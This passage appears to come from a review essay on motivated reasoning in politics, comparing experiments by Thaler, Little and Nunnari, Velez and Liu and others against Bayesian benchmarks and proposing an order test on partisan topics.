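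The feedback does not mention politics, but a Bayesian could still learn from it. Someone who hears that her answers were poor, or that most people disagreed with them, has reason to trust her own judgement less and the signals more. This would work against the effect Merola is looking for. If the feedback makes people resist unwelcome signals, the evidence for a motive will therefore be stronger, but a null result could mean that the two effects cancelled out.

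### Do people defend only the beliefs they care about?

Few people have strong feelings about ranked-choice voting, which might explain why Little and Nunnari found no effect of party endorsements. Defenders of motivated reasoning have often explained null results this way. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this defence by asking each participant to name a political issue that mattered deeply to them. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to that person's position. Velez, who trained with leading proponents of motivated reasoning, writes in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give the theory the most generous test possible.

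Velez and Liu tested for attitude polarisation, where opposing arguments make people more convinced of their original view. They found none in two experiments that used short arguments on both sides, and participants in one of the two became less certain. In a third experiment, a full paragraph arguing against participants' positions weakened their attitudes. People became more extreme or defended their position harder only in two further experiments, where the arguments were hostile and insulting.

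Caring about an issue is therefore not enough to make people reject civil arguments outright. This makes weak attitudes a less convincing explanation for why studies have failed to find such a backlash. It is weaker evidence about Little and Nunnari's result, because a motive can reduce how far people move without reversing the direction. Velez and Liu's experiments have no Bayesian benchmark for how far people should move, so someone who should have moved by 10 points but moved by only 5 would count as persuadable.

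The backlash against insults is not clear evidence of a motive either. A Bayesian may conclude that someone who resorts to abuse has no better arguments. Other participants may have replied in anger and overstated their views.

### Why do the results differ from the median design?

The researchers predict that a Bayesian would show no difference in any experiment in the table, so the last column measures how far the results depart from that prediction.

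| Experiment | What participants judged | Source of the motive | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler's median design | Whether a message was true | Party loyalty | 9-point gap in trust |
| Little and Nunnari, endorsements | Support for a ballot measure | Their party's endorsement | None (−0.8 points) |
| Little and Nunnari, arguing | Support for a ballot measure | The side they had to argue | 4.7 points |
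| Celniker, death penalty | Quality of a study (1 to 7) | Existing opinion | 0.28 points for each point of support |
| Lilley and Wheaton | Political opinions | Existing ideology | Facts changed opinions less than people expected |
| Barron and colleagues | Likelihood of factual claims (1 to 5) | A reminder of their values | Left–right gap grew by 0.20 points |

The endorsement experiment is the only clear null result. Little and Nunnari infer from their two experiments that arguing does more than partisanship to activate motivated reasoning. Thaler's participants showed a clear gap without having to argue for anything. If a motive caused that gap, motivated reasoning doesn't always require arguing.

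One possible reason for the difference is how a motive enters people's judgement. Suppose a motive as strong as Thaler's estimates imply (an *M* of about 1.25) acted every time someone read new information. People who learned the endorsement first would then apply the motive one more time than people who learned it last, because it would also act when they read the reason. Learning the endorsement first would therefore increase its effect by about 11 points for voters near 50%, and by about 7 points for voters near 20% or 80%. Little and Nunnari's data clearly rule this out for their ballot measures.

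If the motive affects only the final judgement, an order test can't detect it, because it multiplies the odds by the same amount in either order. A motive as large as the one Thaler found could by itself produce most of the 12-point effect of endorsements, but so could an honest belief that one's own party knows best. The median design can detect a motive that acts only once, because participants have only the message to react to.

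The topics were also very different. Thaler asked about crime under Obama, climate change and gun laws, on which partisans have had years to form a preference. Little and Nunnari had to choose measures that divided politicians within both parties so that they could vary the endorsements. Their participants had only just learned which answer suited their side. Thaler's gap fell to 3.5 points on new or altered questions, so it would make sense for the motive to be weaker on less familiar topics.

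Statistical power may explain part of the contrast between Little and Nunnari's two experiments. Participants in the arguing experiment read four pieces of information instead of one, and changing these from all unfavourable to all favourable raised support by about 10 points. That is more than twice the effect of the information in the endorsement experiment, so filtering would have been easier to detect. If people in the endorsement experiment had filtered their single reason about as strongly as the arguers seem to have filtered theirs, the order effect would have been roughly 1 point, which is at the very edge of what the data exclude. The researchers also recruited the two samples separately rather than randomly assigning people to evaluate or argue.

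The gap in the median design could instead come from flaws in the design, such as guesses that fall slightly above or below participants' true medians. This error can't explain the positive results of the other experiments, because none of them relies on participants reporting a true median. But each of them is open to a different objection, and most measured something other than trust in a source.

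An order test on one of Thaler's topics would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could show people several real reports about murder rates under an unnamed president, and tell them either before or after the reports that the president was Obama. Everyone would end up with the same information, so a Bayesian's final estimate should not depend on when the name appears. If learning the name first rather than last raised Republicans' estimates and lowered Democrats', motivated reasoning would be the likely cause. The same participants could take the median test, which would show whether the people with the largest trust gaps are also the most sensitive to order.
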